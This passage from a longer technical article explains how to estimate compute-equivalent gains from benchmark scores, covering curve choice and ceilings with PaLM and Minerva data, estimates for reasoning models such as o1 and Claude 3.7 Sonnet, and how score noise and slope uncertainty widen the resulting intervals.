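*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) gives the scores of all three PaLM models and of the Minerva models fine-tuned from them. Besides the gain of 1,700 on MATH, Davidson and colleagues calculated that fine-tuning alone gave log-linear gains of 67 on OCWCourses (272 university-level problems from MIT course materials), 5 on GSM8K and 5 on MMLU-STEM.

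GSM8K and MATH make a good comparison because PaLM covers most of the relevant range on one and almost none of it on the other. Both require a written answer, so the floor is close to zero, and the calculation below sets the ceiling at 100%. Each curve then has two free parameters. Compute in the PaLM family is proportional to parameters. The exact counts are 8.63, 62.50 and 540.35 billion, which makes the middle model's compute 7.2 times the smallest model's and the largest model's 8.6 times the middle one's. Ordinary least squares, on the scale where each curve is straight, gives these fits:

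| | GSM8K: 8B, 62B, 540B | MATH: 8B, 62B, 540B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measured PaLM scores | 4.1, 33.0, 56.5 | 1.5, 4.4, 8.8 |
| Log-linear | 5.4, 30.5, 57.7 | 1.3, 4.8, 8.6 |
| Sigmoid | 5.4, 22.3, 62.7 | 1.6, 3.8, 9.4 |
| Power law in log accuracy | 5.3, 27.4, 58.9 | 1.6, 4.1, 9.0 |

On MATH, all three curves are within 0.6 points of every measured score. On GSM8K, the line is the closest and the sigmoid misses the middle model by 11 points. Dividing each equivalent compute by the base model's actual compute gives these gains:

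| Enhanced model | Score | Log-linear | Sigmoid | Power law in log accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, Minerva 8B | 16.2 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| GSM8K, Minerva 8B with voting | 28.4 | 6.2 | 11 | 7.8 |
| GSM8K, Minerva 62B | 52.4 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| GSM8K, Minerva 62B with voting | 68.5 | 20 | 12 | 19 |
| MATH, Minerva 8B | 14.1 | 1,400 | 180 | 300 |
| MATH, Minerva 8B with voting | 25.4 | 830,000 | 910 | 4,400 |

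The log-linear MATH figures are close to the published 1,700 and 1.2 million. They differ partly because such a shallow line magnifies small differences in the inputs. For example, rounding the parameter counts to 8, 62 and 540 billion raises the 1,400 figure to 1,600. The published gain of 5 on GSM8K is close to the 62-billion-parameter model's 5.7.

The first three rows are inside the measured range. The curves agree to within 10% for Minerva 62B but differ by up to a factor of two for Minerva 8B. Minerva 8B with voting scored 28.4, below PaLM 62B's 33.0, so its gain must be below 7.2 if PaLM's scores rise with compute. The sigmoid gives 11 and the power law 7.8. Both gains are too high because the curves pass below PaLM 62B's actual score and overestimate the compute needed to reach 28.4.

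Most of this disagreement disappears if each curve passes exactly through the two PaLM models on either side of the enhanced score. The gains for Minerva 8B with voting are then 5.3, 6.1 and 5.7, in the same order as in the table. For Minerva 62B they are 5.9, 6.0 and 5.8. The gains differ most for Minerva 8B without voting, at 2.3, 3.4 and 2.9, because its score falls in the wide gap between the PaLM scores of 4.1 and 33.0. In this example, the shape of the curve changes the gain by a factor of at most 1.5 within the measured range.

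Outside the range of PaLM scores, the estimates soon diverge. Minerva 62B with voting is only 12 points above the best PaLM score on GSM8K, but the three curves give gains of 20, 12 and 19. On MATH, where even the weakest enhanced model beats every PaLM model, the largest estimate for Minerva 8B with voting is about 900 times the smallest. For Minerva 62B with voting, which scored 43.4, the line gives a gain of 3 billion, the sigmoid 780 and the power law 26,000.

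The line gives such large numbers because it adds 4.1 points per tenfold increase in compute at every scale. PaLM's scores suggest that this is too slow, since they rose by 3.4 points per tenfold increase between the first two models and by 4.7 between the last two. Scores accelerate like this when a model family is just starting to rise above the benchmark's floor. Both S-shaped curves allow for the acceleration, but it ends at different points on each. Starting from a score of 25%, another tenfold increase in compute raises the score to 48% on the fitted sigmoid and only 36% on the power law. No PaLM model scored above 9%, so we can't tell from these data which curve is right.

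### Why the ceiling matters

The calculations above put the ceiling at 100%, but many benchmarks contain ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys, so even a perfect model would score lower. The choice of ceiling has little effect at a score of 50% but can have a large effect near the top, because the inverse of the sigmoid divides by Q_max − Q, the distance to the ceiling. If the score is 94%, lowering the ceiling from 100% to 96% shrinks that distance from 6 points to 2.

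The next table shows the equivalent compute as a multiple of M, with b = 0.5 and a floor of zero:

| Assumed ceiling | Enhanced score of 60% | Enhanced score of 94% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 2.3 | 250 |
| 96% | 2.8 | 2,200 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 8,800 |

With the rest of the curve held fixed, lowering the ceiling by five points multiplies the estimated gain by 1.3 for a model that scores 60% and by 36 for a model that scores 94%. If the ceiling is 94% or lower, no finite amount of compute on the curve corresponds to a score of 94%, so the second model's gain can't be calculated.

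It is tempting to let the fit find the ceiling. Krajewski and colleagues tried this by adding a constant E to their power law:

−ln Q = A/C^α + E.

The ceiling is then e^(−E), and the inverse becomes C = (A/(−ln Q − E))^(1/α). The results were believable on three benchmarks, with fitted ceilings of 0.90 for PIQA, 0.91 for HellaSwag (a test of choosing the likeliest continuation of a description) and 0.95 for LAMBADA. The errors on held-out models fell from 1.5 to 0.2 points on PIQA, from 3.0 to 0.8 on HellaSwag and from 2.6 to 1.7 on LAMBADA. But the fit also gave ceilings of 0.78 for WinoGrande (a test of working out what a pronoun refers to) and 0.51 for WebQS, which the Apple team considers unlikely to be correct. None of the models used in those two fits had come near a perfect score, so their scores gave little information about where the ceiling was.

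The PaLM scores on GSM8K are an even clearer example. A sigmoid with a floor of zero and a free ceiling has three parameters, so it can fit all three models' scores exactly, and the fitted ceiling is 58.5%. Minerva 540B scored 58.8%, which is above that ceiling, so it would have no equivalent compute, even though PaLM 540B scored 56.5% without any fine-tuning. The gain for Minerva 62B would fall to 3.7. The true ceiling of GSM8K must be higher than 58.5%, because Minerva 540B with voting scored 78.5%.

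Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the same formula as the Apple team, including the constant E, to the pass rates of the Pythia models on GSM8K. At the smallest number of attempts per problem, E was about 2, which means a ceiling of about 14%. By about 100 attempts, E had fallen to roughly zero. The problems were the same throughout, so faulty questions can't have caused the 14% ceiling.

A fitted ceiling may also be a real limit of the training method. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that more precise arithmetic in a model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 on the same kind of problems. If a baseline family has a limit like this, an enhanced model can exceed it, and "no equivalent compute" is the correct answer. If the limit instead comes from wrong answer keys, it applies to the enhanced model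 too.

The same study is the best evidence that sigmoids can be easier to fit than power laws, though it plots scores against reinforcement-learning compute, measured in GPU-hours, rather than pretraining compute. Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours and tested it regularly on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems. Its pass rate levelled off near 0.65. A sigmoid fitted to the results from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours gave the same ceiling. A power law predicted a ceiling of 1.0 with the earlier start and 0.74 with the later one.

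The power law in this comparison was Q = A − D/C^B, where Q is the pass rate itself, so the result does not count against the Apple curve. It also does not show that fitting a sigmoid would identify the ceiling for a family like PaLM, because this fit used about 75 measurements from one training run, and the curve had already begun to flatten. Even so, three repeated runs with the same recipe gave ceilings that varied by up to 0.015 in either direction.

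### Choosing and checking a curve

If the enhanced score lies between the scores of two measured models, interpolating with two or three different curve shapes is usually enough, and the spread of the results shows how much the choice matters. For a longer range, a sigmoid with fixed limits and the power law in log accuracy are reasonable defaults, and a straight line is a useful third check in the middle of the scale. The floor should be the guessing rate, measured if possible. The ceiling should come from inspecting the questions or from the best score any model has reached, which is a lower bound on the ceiling. Fitting the ceiling as a free parameter makes sense only if the model family's scores have visibly flattened.

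The curve then has to agree with the simple bounds from pairs of models. Checking against these bounds revealed two bad estimates for Minerva 8B. Another check is to fit the curve without the largest model, then use it to estimate how much compute that model's score would require. The table below shows the results for PaLM, with each curve drawn through the two smaller models. PaLM 540B actually used 8.6 times as much compute as PaLM 62B.

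| Curve | GSM8K: predicted score of PaLM 540B | GSM8K: compute relative to PaLM 62B | MATH: predicted score of PaLM 540B | MATH: compute relative to PaLM 62B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual | 56.5 | 8.6 | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Log-linear | 64 | 5.0 | 7.6 | 20 |
| Sigmoid | 88 | 2.2 | 13 | 3.8 |
| Power law in log accuracy | 70 | 3.5 | 10 | 5.4 |

On MATH, the line predicts the score best, with an error of 1.2 points compared with 1.6 for the power law. But the line overestimates the compute by a factor of 2.3, while the power law underestimates it by a factor of 1.6. The error in compute is the relevant one for a compute-equivalent gain, and it is smaller for the power law on MATH and for the line on GSM8K. The sigmoid with a ceiling of 100% predicts both score and compute badly on GSM8K.

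These errors arise over a single ninefold step. Estimating the MATH gain for Minerva 8B requires extending the curve past the largest PaLM model by another factor of 3 to 22, depending on which curve is fitted. Direct comparison with PaLM 540B gives a lower bound of 63 on the gain (67 with rounded parameter counts), while extrapolation gives a range of 180 to 1,400.

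## What has the method found for reasoning models?

A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely through reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI introduced the first one, o1, in 2024. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that early reasoning models did about as well on science and mathematics benchmarks as their base models would have with ten times the pretraining compute. This estimate is rough, with a plausible range of 1 to 100 times.

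### Epoch AI's calculation

Epoch AI fitted a sigmoid to the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models as a function of their pretraining compute. It then paired each reasoning model with the model OpenAI had probably built it from, which for o1 was GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, the curve reaches o1's score at about 9 times GPT-4o's pretraining compute, so the estimated gain is about 9.

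Epoch AI repeated the calculation on two mathematics benchmarks: MATH level 5, which consists of high-school competition problems, and OTIS Mock AIME. It also tried other reasoning models, namely o1-preview, o1 at its medium and high reasoning settings, and o3 at its high setting, but had no Mock AIME score for o1 at the high setting. Across the three benchmarks, the gains were on the order of 10, and they were larger on Mock AIME than on MATH.

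A second estimate compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It assumes that the newer model is just the older one with some reasoning training. Epoch AI finds this plausible because Anthropic called Claude 3.7 Sonnet an "upgraded version" of its predecessor. The gains were broadly similar to those for GPT-4o, between 1 and 100 with a central value of about 10.

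With the largest thinking budget, 64,000 tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times higher on Mock AIME than on GPQA Diamond. But the Claude models gained more on MATH than on Mock AIME, while OpenAI's models gained more on Mock AIME. So even among mathematics tests, one family's results don't reliably show where another family will gain most.

Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training was plausibly a larger advance than the Transformer, at least on these benchmarks. But either could be the larger advance, because some of Gundlach and colleagues' figures for the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM are above 10 and others are below it.

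Reasoning models improved much less on many tasks. OpenAI reportedly found that o1-preview was hardly better than GPT-4o at personal writing and editing, which implies a compute-equivalent gain close to 1. Epoch AI compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on all the benchmarks for which it had suitable pairs. Scores showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks, and rose by more than 5 percentage points on most of the others. Reasoning models made little progress on GeoBench, which tests the ability to identify where a photograph was taken, or on a test of creative fiction.

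A likely explanation is that developers can check mathematical answers automatically, which makes them easy to train on. Benchmarks also favour tasks that can be checked automatically, so the 10% probably understates the share of real work that reasoning training leaves unchanged. The pattern has exceptions, though. On AidanBench, which tests open-ended answers, o1 and two versions of o3-mini beat GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model without reasoning training.

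### Reasoning training and longer thinking

A reasoning model has had more training than its base model and writes far more before answering. Researchers can separate these two effects in Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it can answer with or without "extended thinking". Epoch AI divided the gain with extended thinking by the gain without it, for three thinking budgets, and found that training and longer thinking contributed about equally.

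"Equally" here means equal factors. If the total gain is 10, each contributes √10, or about 3.2, because gains multiply.

This split between training and thinking is imprecise. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some of the gain attributed to training comes from longer thinking. The two effects also depend on each other, because a model may need reasoning training to make good use of a long thinking budget. In that case, part of the benefit attributed to thinking is due to training. Testing this would require giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a similar budget, for instance by having it answer each question many times and taking a majority vote.

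Without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Extended thinking increased its output by another factor of 10 to 20, for a total of 20 to 60 times as many tokens. If the two models are the same size, each answer with extended thinking used roughly that many times as much compute.

If the pretraining compute were instead increased tenfold, a compute-optimal model would have about √10, or 3.2, times as many parameters, so an answer of the original length would take only about 3.2 times as much compute. The larger model would need far more compute to train than the reasoning model, but much less to answer each question. A reasoning model with a compute-equivalent gain of 10 therefore doesn't save compute over the larger model when it has to answer a great many questions.

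### Did the paired models share a base?

OpenAI does not say which base model it used for each reasoning model. AI Futures' *Making sense of OpenAI's models* describes the connections as a giant dependency graph and offers only a best guess at them. Epoch AI considers its pairing of o3 with GPT-4o the most speculative of its pairs, because OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead.

Better evidence appeared in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published pretraining losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra and Denain (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out text from OpenAI's codebase.

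The measure is log-perplexity, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each token, averaged over the text. Lower values are better, and a value of 0.904 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.904), or about 40%, per token.

Kaplan set these losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

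| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have matching losses, as expected if they share a base model. The loss for o3 is slightly lower, which could be because it has a different base model, because it had further pretraining, or because the figures are imprecise.

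Equal losses do not prove that two models have the same base, because OpenAI's losses fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, according to Cotra and Denain. thezvi (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, though they were released almost three years apart. He also reports that the held-out dataset was small and that a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may distort comparisons between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

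The compute-equivalent gain, though, depends less on whether o3 and GPT-4o share a base than on whether their bases are about equally good. Suppose GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4o. That would fit OpenAI's history of using about 100 times more training compute for each whole-numbered GPT generation, or 10 times for half a generation. The tenfold increase would have lowered the loss by 0.028, so the 0.002 difference between GPT-4o and o3 corresponds to a factor of 10^(0.002/0.028), or about 1.2, in compute. If loss on code is a fair guide to pretraining quality, better pretraining could then explain only a small part of o3's gain.

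Faisal's results also support comparing the Claude pair. Faisal reports nearly identical losses for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 version (often called Claude 3.6) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose index scores were 130, 133 and 140. The rise from 130 to 133 came before Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning training, so changes after pretraining can raise scores without reasoning training. Some of the last seven points may have come from similar changes.

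### A cross-check with GPT-4.5

The same table allows the kind of comparison Davidson and colleagues used for GPT-3. GPT-4.5 had more pretraining compute than GPT-4o and no reasoning training, yet o1 scored higher. On this index, o1's compute-equivalent gain is therefore greater than the ratio of GPT-4.5's compute to GPT-4o's, so it is above 10 if GPT-4.5 used 10 times as much.

Log-linear extrapolation gives an estimate of the gain rather than a bound. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points above GPT-4o, and o1 scored 15.5 points above GPT-4o, so o1's estimated gain is R^(15.5/10). That is about 35 if R is 10, but only 12 if R is 5. For o3, which scored 22 points above GPT-4o, the estimates are about 160 and 34. These estimates rest on two baseline models and a guess at R, so the bound deserves more weight.

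If anything, the bound is conservative, because OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 later than GPT-4o and probably with better methods. With GPT-4o's methods, the same compute would have produced a weaker model, and o1 would have beaten it by more.

### Better methods make the curve too steep

That last point also affects Epoch AI's sigmoid. The calculation should compare GPT-4o with hypothetical larger models trained by the same recipe, but the actual GPT models come from successive generations, and each new generation generally had better training methods as well as more compute. Fitting a curve to their scores treats all of the improvement as the effect of compute, so the curve rises too steeply and reaches o1's score at too little compute, which makes the estimated gain too low.

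The size of the error is easy to work out in a simplified case. Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute came with methods that made pretraining h times as efficient. Each step along the curve then raised scores as much as 10 × h times the compute would have done under a fixed recipe. If GPT-4o lies on the fitted curve, the corrected gain is

G_true = G_estimated^(1 + log₁₀ h).

The formula holds for a log-linear fit and also for a sigmoid with fixed limits, which is a straight line after the transformation described earlier. An estimate of 9 would change as follows:

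| Efficiency improvement per tenfold increase in compute | Corrected gain |
| --- | --- |
| None | 9 |
| 2 times | 17 |
| 3 times | 26 |
| 10 times | 81 |

This agrees with Epoch AI's view that its method may underestimate the gain from reasoning. The correction is an exponent, so it grows with the estimate. A gain of 1 stays at 1, while a gain of 100 becomes about 900 if h is 3.

But the estimate could also be too high if GPT-4o lies above the curve, because Epoch AI divides by GPT-4o's actual compute and so counts GPT-4o's own advantage as part of the gain. If better data or fine-tuning made GPT-4o score as well as the curve predicts for a model with twice its compute, an estimated gain of 9 should really be 4.5.

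Applying both corrections, with h = 3, gives 4.5^1.48, or about 9 again. The errors may not cancel exactly, but Epoch AI's figure is clearly an underestimate only if GPT-4o was close to the trend. The GPT-4.5 comparison suggests a somewhat higher gain, though it uses a different set of benchmarks.

### Ten times more or ten times less

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) expresses the result as a saving, stating that reasoning techniques make it possible to reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could cut pretraining to $20 million and keep later training at $2 million.

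The estimate for o1 measures extra compute, though, which can differ from the compute saved. If reasoning training helps larger models more, as chain-of-thought prompting does, the saving is less than tenfold.

The illustration also depends on reasoning training adding little compute. Epoch AI thought the reasoning models in its 2025 estimate had most likely used less than 20% more training compute than their base models. Counting an extra 20% would lower a gain from 9 to 7.5, a small change given the other uncertainties.

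That share has probably grown. OpenAI's *introducing o3 and o4 mini* describes a tenfold increase in training compute for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pretraining compute would equal it after eight months. A model with a compute-equivalent gain of 10 would then have only a fivefold advantage per unit of total training compute. Epoch AI expected this growth rate to last little more than a year because post-training would soon take up much of the compute budget.

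### Models released in 2026

There seem to be no published compute-equivalent gains for the leading reasoning models of 2026. To calculate one, an outsider would need the pretraining compute of several models in a family, their scores without reasoning training, and the identity of the base model. The leading developers rarely disclose these. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high, so guessing the compute is risky.

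OpenAI's losses fill only part of the gap, because the company plotted them against release dates. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) writes that he would love to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. One could then at least fit a curve of loss against compute.

Reasoning models also need to be compared with a base model from the same generation. Since early 2026, OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times faster than before. Comparing a late-2026 reasoning model with GPT-4o would therefore mix two years of pretraining improvements with the effect of reasoning training.

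The closest substitute uses open-weight models, whose base versions anyone can download and test. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its release date and its base model's loss. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval: 4.8 to 9.0), about half the rate at which the best open-weight reasoning models improved overall.

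Ivanov's result suggests that post-training and longer thinking together kept producing large improvements after the first reasoning models. It measures progress from one reasoning model to the next, whereas Epoch AI measured the first step from an ordinary model to a reasoning model. It also isn't a compute-equivalent gain. To convert the 6.9 points into compute, one would first use his formula to find the reduction in loss that raises the index by the same amount, then find how much extra pretraining produces that reduction. The second step requires a loss curve for a single model family, but his 19 models come from several developers.

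## How far does noise in the scores move the result?

Epoch AI's estimate of a gain of about 9 for o1 uses scores on GPQA Diamond, which has only 198 questions. A model that gets about half of them right has a standard error (the typical size of the random error in its score) of about 3.6 points. An error of that size changes the compute-equivalent gain by a factor of 1.5 if the baseline curve rises by 20 points per tenfold increase in compute, and by a factor of 5 if the curve rises by only 5 points.

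### Sources of noise

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two kinds of random error. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, since another 198 equally good questions would include a few more or a few fewer that the model can answer. Prediction noise comes from the model, which may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. The two variances add up to the total. With right-or-wrong marking and one answer per question, the total standard error is

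√(p(1 − p)/N),

where p is the expected score as a fraction and N is the number of questions. For p = 0.5 and N = 198, this gives 0.036, or 3.6 points.

Running the benchmark again measures only the prediction noise, because the questions stay the same. That is enough for someone who cares only about these 198 questions. But most people treat GPQA Diamond as a sample of hard science questions, so the data noise matters to them too.

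Training adds noise that this formula leaves out. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained twenty models with 1 billion parameters, ten from different random starting values and ten with the training data in different orders. They also found that ARC-Challenge scores spanned 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints (copies saved during training) of a 1-billion-parameter model. On a curve with a slope of 5, that range corresponds to a factor of 2.2 in compute.

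Benchmarks whose scores varied a lot between neighbouring checkpoints also tended to be sensitive to the starting values (R² = 0.82) and the data order (R² = 0.86). Comparing checkpoints can therefore identify noisy benchmarks without extra training runs.

Prompt format and the rules for extracting an answer also affect scores. Wang counts them as prediction noise, but they can bias a compute-equivalent gain in one direction. Suppose the base model loses five points because the scoring program fails to extract its answers, and the enhancement makes the model state its answers clearly. With a slope of 5, those five points alone produce a gain of 10. Running more questions won't remove this error. The remedy is to read a sample of the answers the program marked wrong.

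### From points to factors

For a log-linear fit, the logarithm of the gain is the rise in score divided by the slope b. If the measured rise is wrong by δ points, the logarithm of the gain is wrong by δ/b, and the gain itself is wrong by a factor of

10^(δ/b).

The error doesn't depend on the size of the gain, as long as the slope is known exactly.

Every model that takes the full GPQA Diamond answers the same 198 questions. If those questions are unusually hard, both models score lower, and much of the effect cancels in the difference. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of the difference is usually about the same as that of a single score, here 3.6 points. If the two models had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the rise would be √2 × 3.6, or 5.0 points. Wang's rule of thumb comes from pairs whose scores differed by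 less than five standard errors, or about 18 points on GPQA Diamond.

Anyone with question-by-question results can calculate the figure directly. If the enhancement corrects f answers and spoils s, the standard error of the rise, as a fraction, is

√(f + s − (f − s)²/N) / N.

An enhancement that corrects 49 of the 198 answers and spoils 9 raises the score by 20 points, with a standard error of 3.6.

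Asking each question several times reduces the prediction noise but not the data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Wang found that the data part of the standard error was typically less than half the prediction part. If the data part is exactly half the prediction part on GPQA Diamond, asking each question 16 times reduces the standard error of the rise from 3.6 to 1.8 points.

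The next table gives 95% intervals, which extend 1.96 standard errors in each direction. The estimated gain is 10 in every case, which corresponds to a score increase of 20 points on the steep curve and 5 points on the shallow one.

| Test | Standard error of the rise | Slope 20: factor either way | Slope 20: interval | Slope 5: factor either way | Slope 5: interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
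| Different questions | 5.0 | 3.1 | 3.2 to 31 | 93 | 0.11 to 930 |
| Same questions | 3.6 | 2.2 | 4.5 to 22 | 25 | 0.40 to 250 |
| Same questions, 16 answers each | 1.8 | 1.5 | 6.7 to 15 | 5.0 | 2.0 to 50 |

On the shallow curve with one answer per question, the interval includes 1, so the test can't show that the enhancement helps. Narrowing that interval to a factor of 2 either way would take about 4,200 questions, compared with about 265 on the steep curve.

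On a curved baseline, the effect of a score error depends mostly on the slope near the enhanced score, and overestimating the score can have a larger or smaller effect than underestimating it by the same amount. Take a sigmoid with limits of 0 and 100% and a steepness of 0.5. At a score of 60%, an error of three points in either direction changes the equivalent compute by a factor of about 1.3. At 94%, three extra points multiply it by 4.3, while three fewer divide it by 2.4.

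### Uncertainty in the slope

These intervals treat the slope as exact, but it is also estimated from noisy scores. For large gains, error in the slope can matter more than error in the rise. Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of about 400 for LATS on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark. LATS scored 39 points higher than an older agent program. They took the slope from the 15-point difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, assuming a tenfold difference in compute, which gives 10^(39/15) ≈ 400.

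If the 39 points are off by three in either direction, the gain is between 250 and 630. If the 15 points are off by three, it is between 150 and 1,800. Davidson and colleagues call the estimate very uncertain because they fit the line to only two models.

Statisticians call this kind of problem inverse prediction, or calibration. In *investr*, a paper about a statistical software package, Greenwell and Schubert Kabban give the example of a field test for arsenic in water. Researchers fit a line to readings from 32 samples with known amounts of arsenic. When a new sample gives a reading of 3.0, they use the line backwards to estimate that the true amount is 2.93, with a 90% interval from 2.60 to 3.26. In a compute-equivalent gain, compute corresponds to the amount of arsenic and the benchmark score to the reading.

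The difficulty is that the estimate divides one uncertain number by another. Fieller's theorem, named after the British statistician Edgar Fieller, gives an exact interval for such a ratio when the errors follow a normal distribution. Let d be the rise from the enhancement and s the rise from extra compute, with variances v_d and v_s and covariance v_ds. For any candidate value r of the true ratio, d − rs should be close to zero. The interval contains every r for which

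|d − rs| ≤ q √(v_d − 2r v_ds + r² v_s),

where q is 1.96 for a 95% interval with known variances. If the variances are estimates, q comes from Student's t-distribution and is larger.

The set of values that pass this test can take three forms, which *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (von Luxburg and Franz, 2007) describes geometrically. If s is more than q standard errors from zero, the set is an ordinary interval, usually longer on one side of the estimate than the other. If s could be zero but d and s are not both close to zero, the set is everything outside a certain range. If both could be zero together, no ratio is ruled out.

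In the verifier experiment by Lightman and colleagues, process supervision added 8 points, and 200 times more compute added 20. The table below shows how noise affects the result, assuming that each of the three scores has an independent standard error of 1.5 points. Both gains are measured from the same small-model score, so their covariance is 1.5². The last two rows use hypothetical numbers with a flatter baseline.

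| Rise from the enhancement | Rise from 200 times more compute | Estimated gain | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 20 | 8.3 | 3.0 to 22 |
| 8 | 4 | 40,000 | above 170 |
| 2 | 4 | 14 | no limits |

In the second row, the theorem also allows some negative ratios, which would require scores to fall as compute grows. If we assume that baseline scores rise with compute, we can rule these out, which leaves a lower limit but no upper limit. The enhancement is clearly worth a lot of compute, but the baseline is too flat to show how much.

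The common Wald interval is always finite, which many researchers prefer. It uses a linear approximation to calculate a standard error and extends the same distance on both sides of the estimate. But von Luxburg and Franz explain that any method that always gives a bounded interval can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence level, so a nominal 95% interval might contain the true ratio much less than 95% of the time.

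### Calculating an interval from a fitted curve

With several baseline models, one can find the interval by inverting the confidence band around the fitted curve:

1. Fit the baseline curve f(x) to score against x = log₁₀ C.
2. At each x, calculate the standard error of the fitted curve and combine it with the standard error of the enhanced score by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.
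3. Divide p* − f(x) by this combined error.
4. Keep every x for which the result lies between −t and t, where t is the cutoff for the chosen confidence level.
5. Subtract the logarithm of the base model's actual compute from the ends of the range and raise 10 to the resulting powers.

If step 4 keeps every x up to the highest compute considered, and would keep larger ones as well, the gain has no upper limit.

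For a straight line with the same noise at every point, Greenwell and Schubert Kabban give the answer as a formula. The ends of the range are at

x̂ + [g(x̂ − x̄) ± (tσ/b) √((x̂ − x̄)²/S + (1 − g)(1 + 1/n))] / (1 − g),

with g = t²σ²/(b²S). Here x̂ is the estimated logarithm of the equivalent compute, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, n is the number of baseline models, x̄ is the average of their log compute and S is the sum of squared distances from that average. (The paper's own formula for g has S in the wrong place, apparently a misprint.) The interval is finite only if g is below 1, which means that the slope is more than t standard errors from zero. The Wald interval is what remains when g is set to zero.

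In the invented family of four models from earlier, raising the third model's score from 37 to 45 gave a compute-equivalent gain of 3.2. The scatter around the line implies a σ of about 3.2 points. If σ were known exactly, the 95% interval for the gain would be 0.63 to 23. But σ is estimated from only four models, which raises t from 1.96 to 4.3 and widens the interval to between 0.09 and 1,700.

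Bootstrapping is easier when the curve is complicated and question-by-question results are available:

1. Draw N questions at random from the benchmark, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Use this same draw to recalculate the scores of all the baseline models and the enhanced model.
3. Fit the curve again and calculate the gain.
4. Repeat several thousand times.
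5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the gains.

Some draws may give a flat curve, or an enhanced score above the curve's ceiling. The gains from those draws should count as infinite, because discarding them would make the upper limit too low. This bootstrap covers data and prediction noise, but not training noise or the error from choosing the wrong shape of curve.

Without question-by-question results, one can instead add random errors to the published scores, for example by drawing from the distances between the baseline scores and the curve. A common mistake is to vary the baseline scores but treat the enhanced score as exact. Greenwell and Schubert Kabban show the effect with an experiment that estimated the concentration of a chemical in soil from the weight of garden cress. The estimate was 2.26, with a 95% interval of 2.04 to 2.52 when the weights of the new plants, which correspond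 to the enhanced score, were held fixed. When those weights varied too, the interval was 1.82 to 2.95, more than twice as wide.

### Ways to reduce the noise

Averaging the scores of several answers per question reduces noise without changing the expected score, so the benchmark still measures the same thing. Majority voting also reduces noise, but it usually raises the score and is itself an enhancement. Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes a model's answers less varied, can change the expected score too. In Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, a test of understanding code, lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.2 shifted most of the noise from predictions to data but left the total about the same.

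Averaging over checkpoints also reduces training noise. Wang compared two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. With one checkpoint from each run, the difference between them was 1.7 standard errors, too small to be convincing. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

Heineman and colleagues tested whether less noise leads to better scaling predictions, using 30 benchmarks and hundreds of models with 60 million to 32 billion parameters. They fitted curves to small models, predicted the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model, and measured noise as the variation over that model's last 30 checkpoints. Noisier benchmarks had larger prediction errors, and noise accounted for about 43% of the variation in error between benchmarks. Averaging the small models' final checkpoints reduced the error on 20 of the 30 benchmarks.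 The error fell from 7.5% to 3.9% on GSM8K but rose from 7.7% to 8.9% on HumanEval, a programming test.

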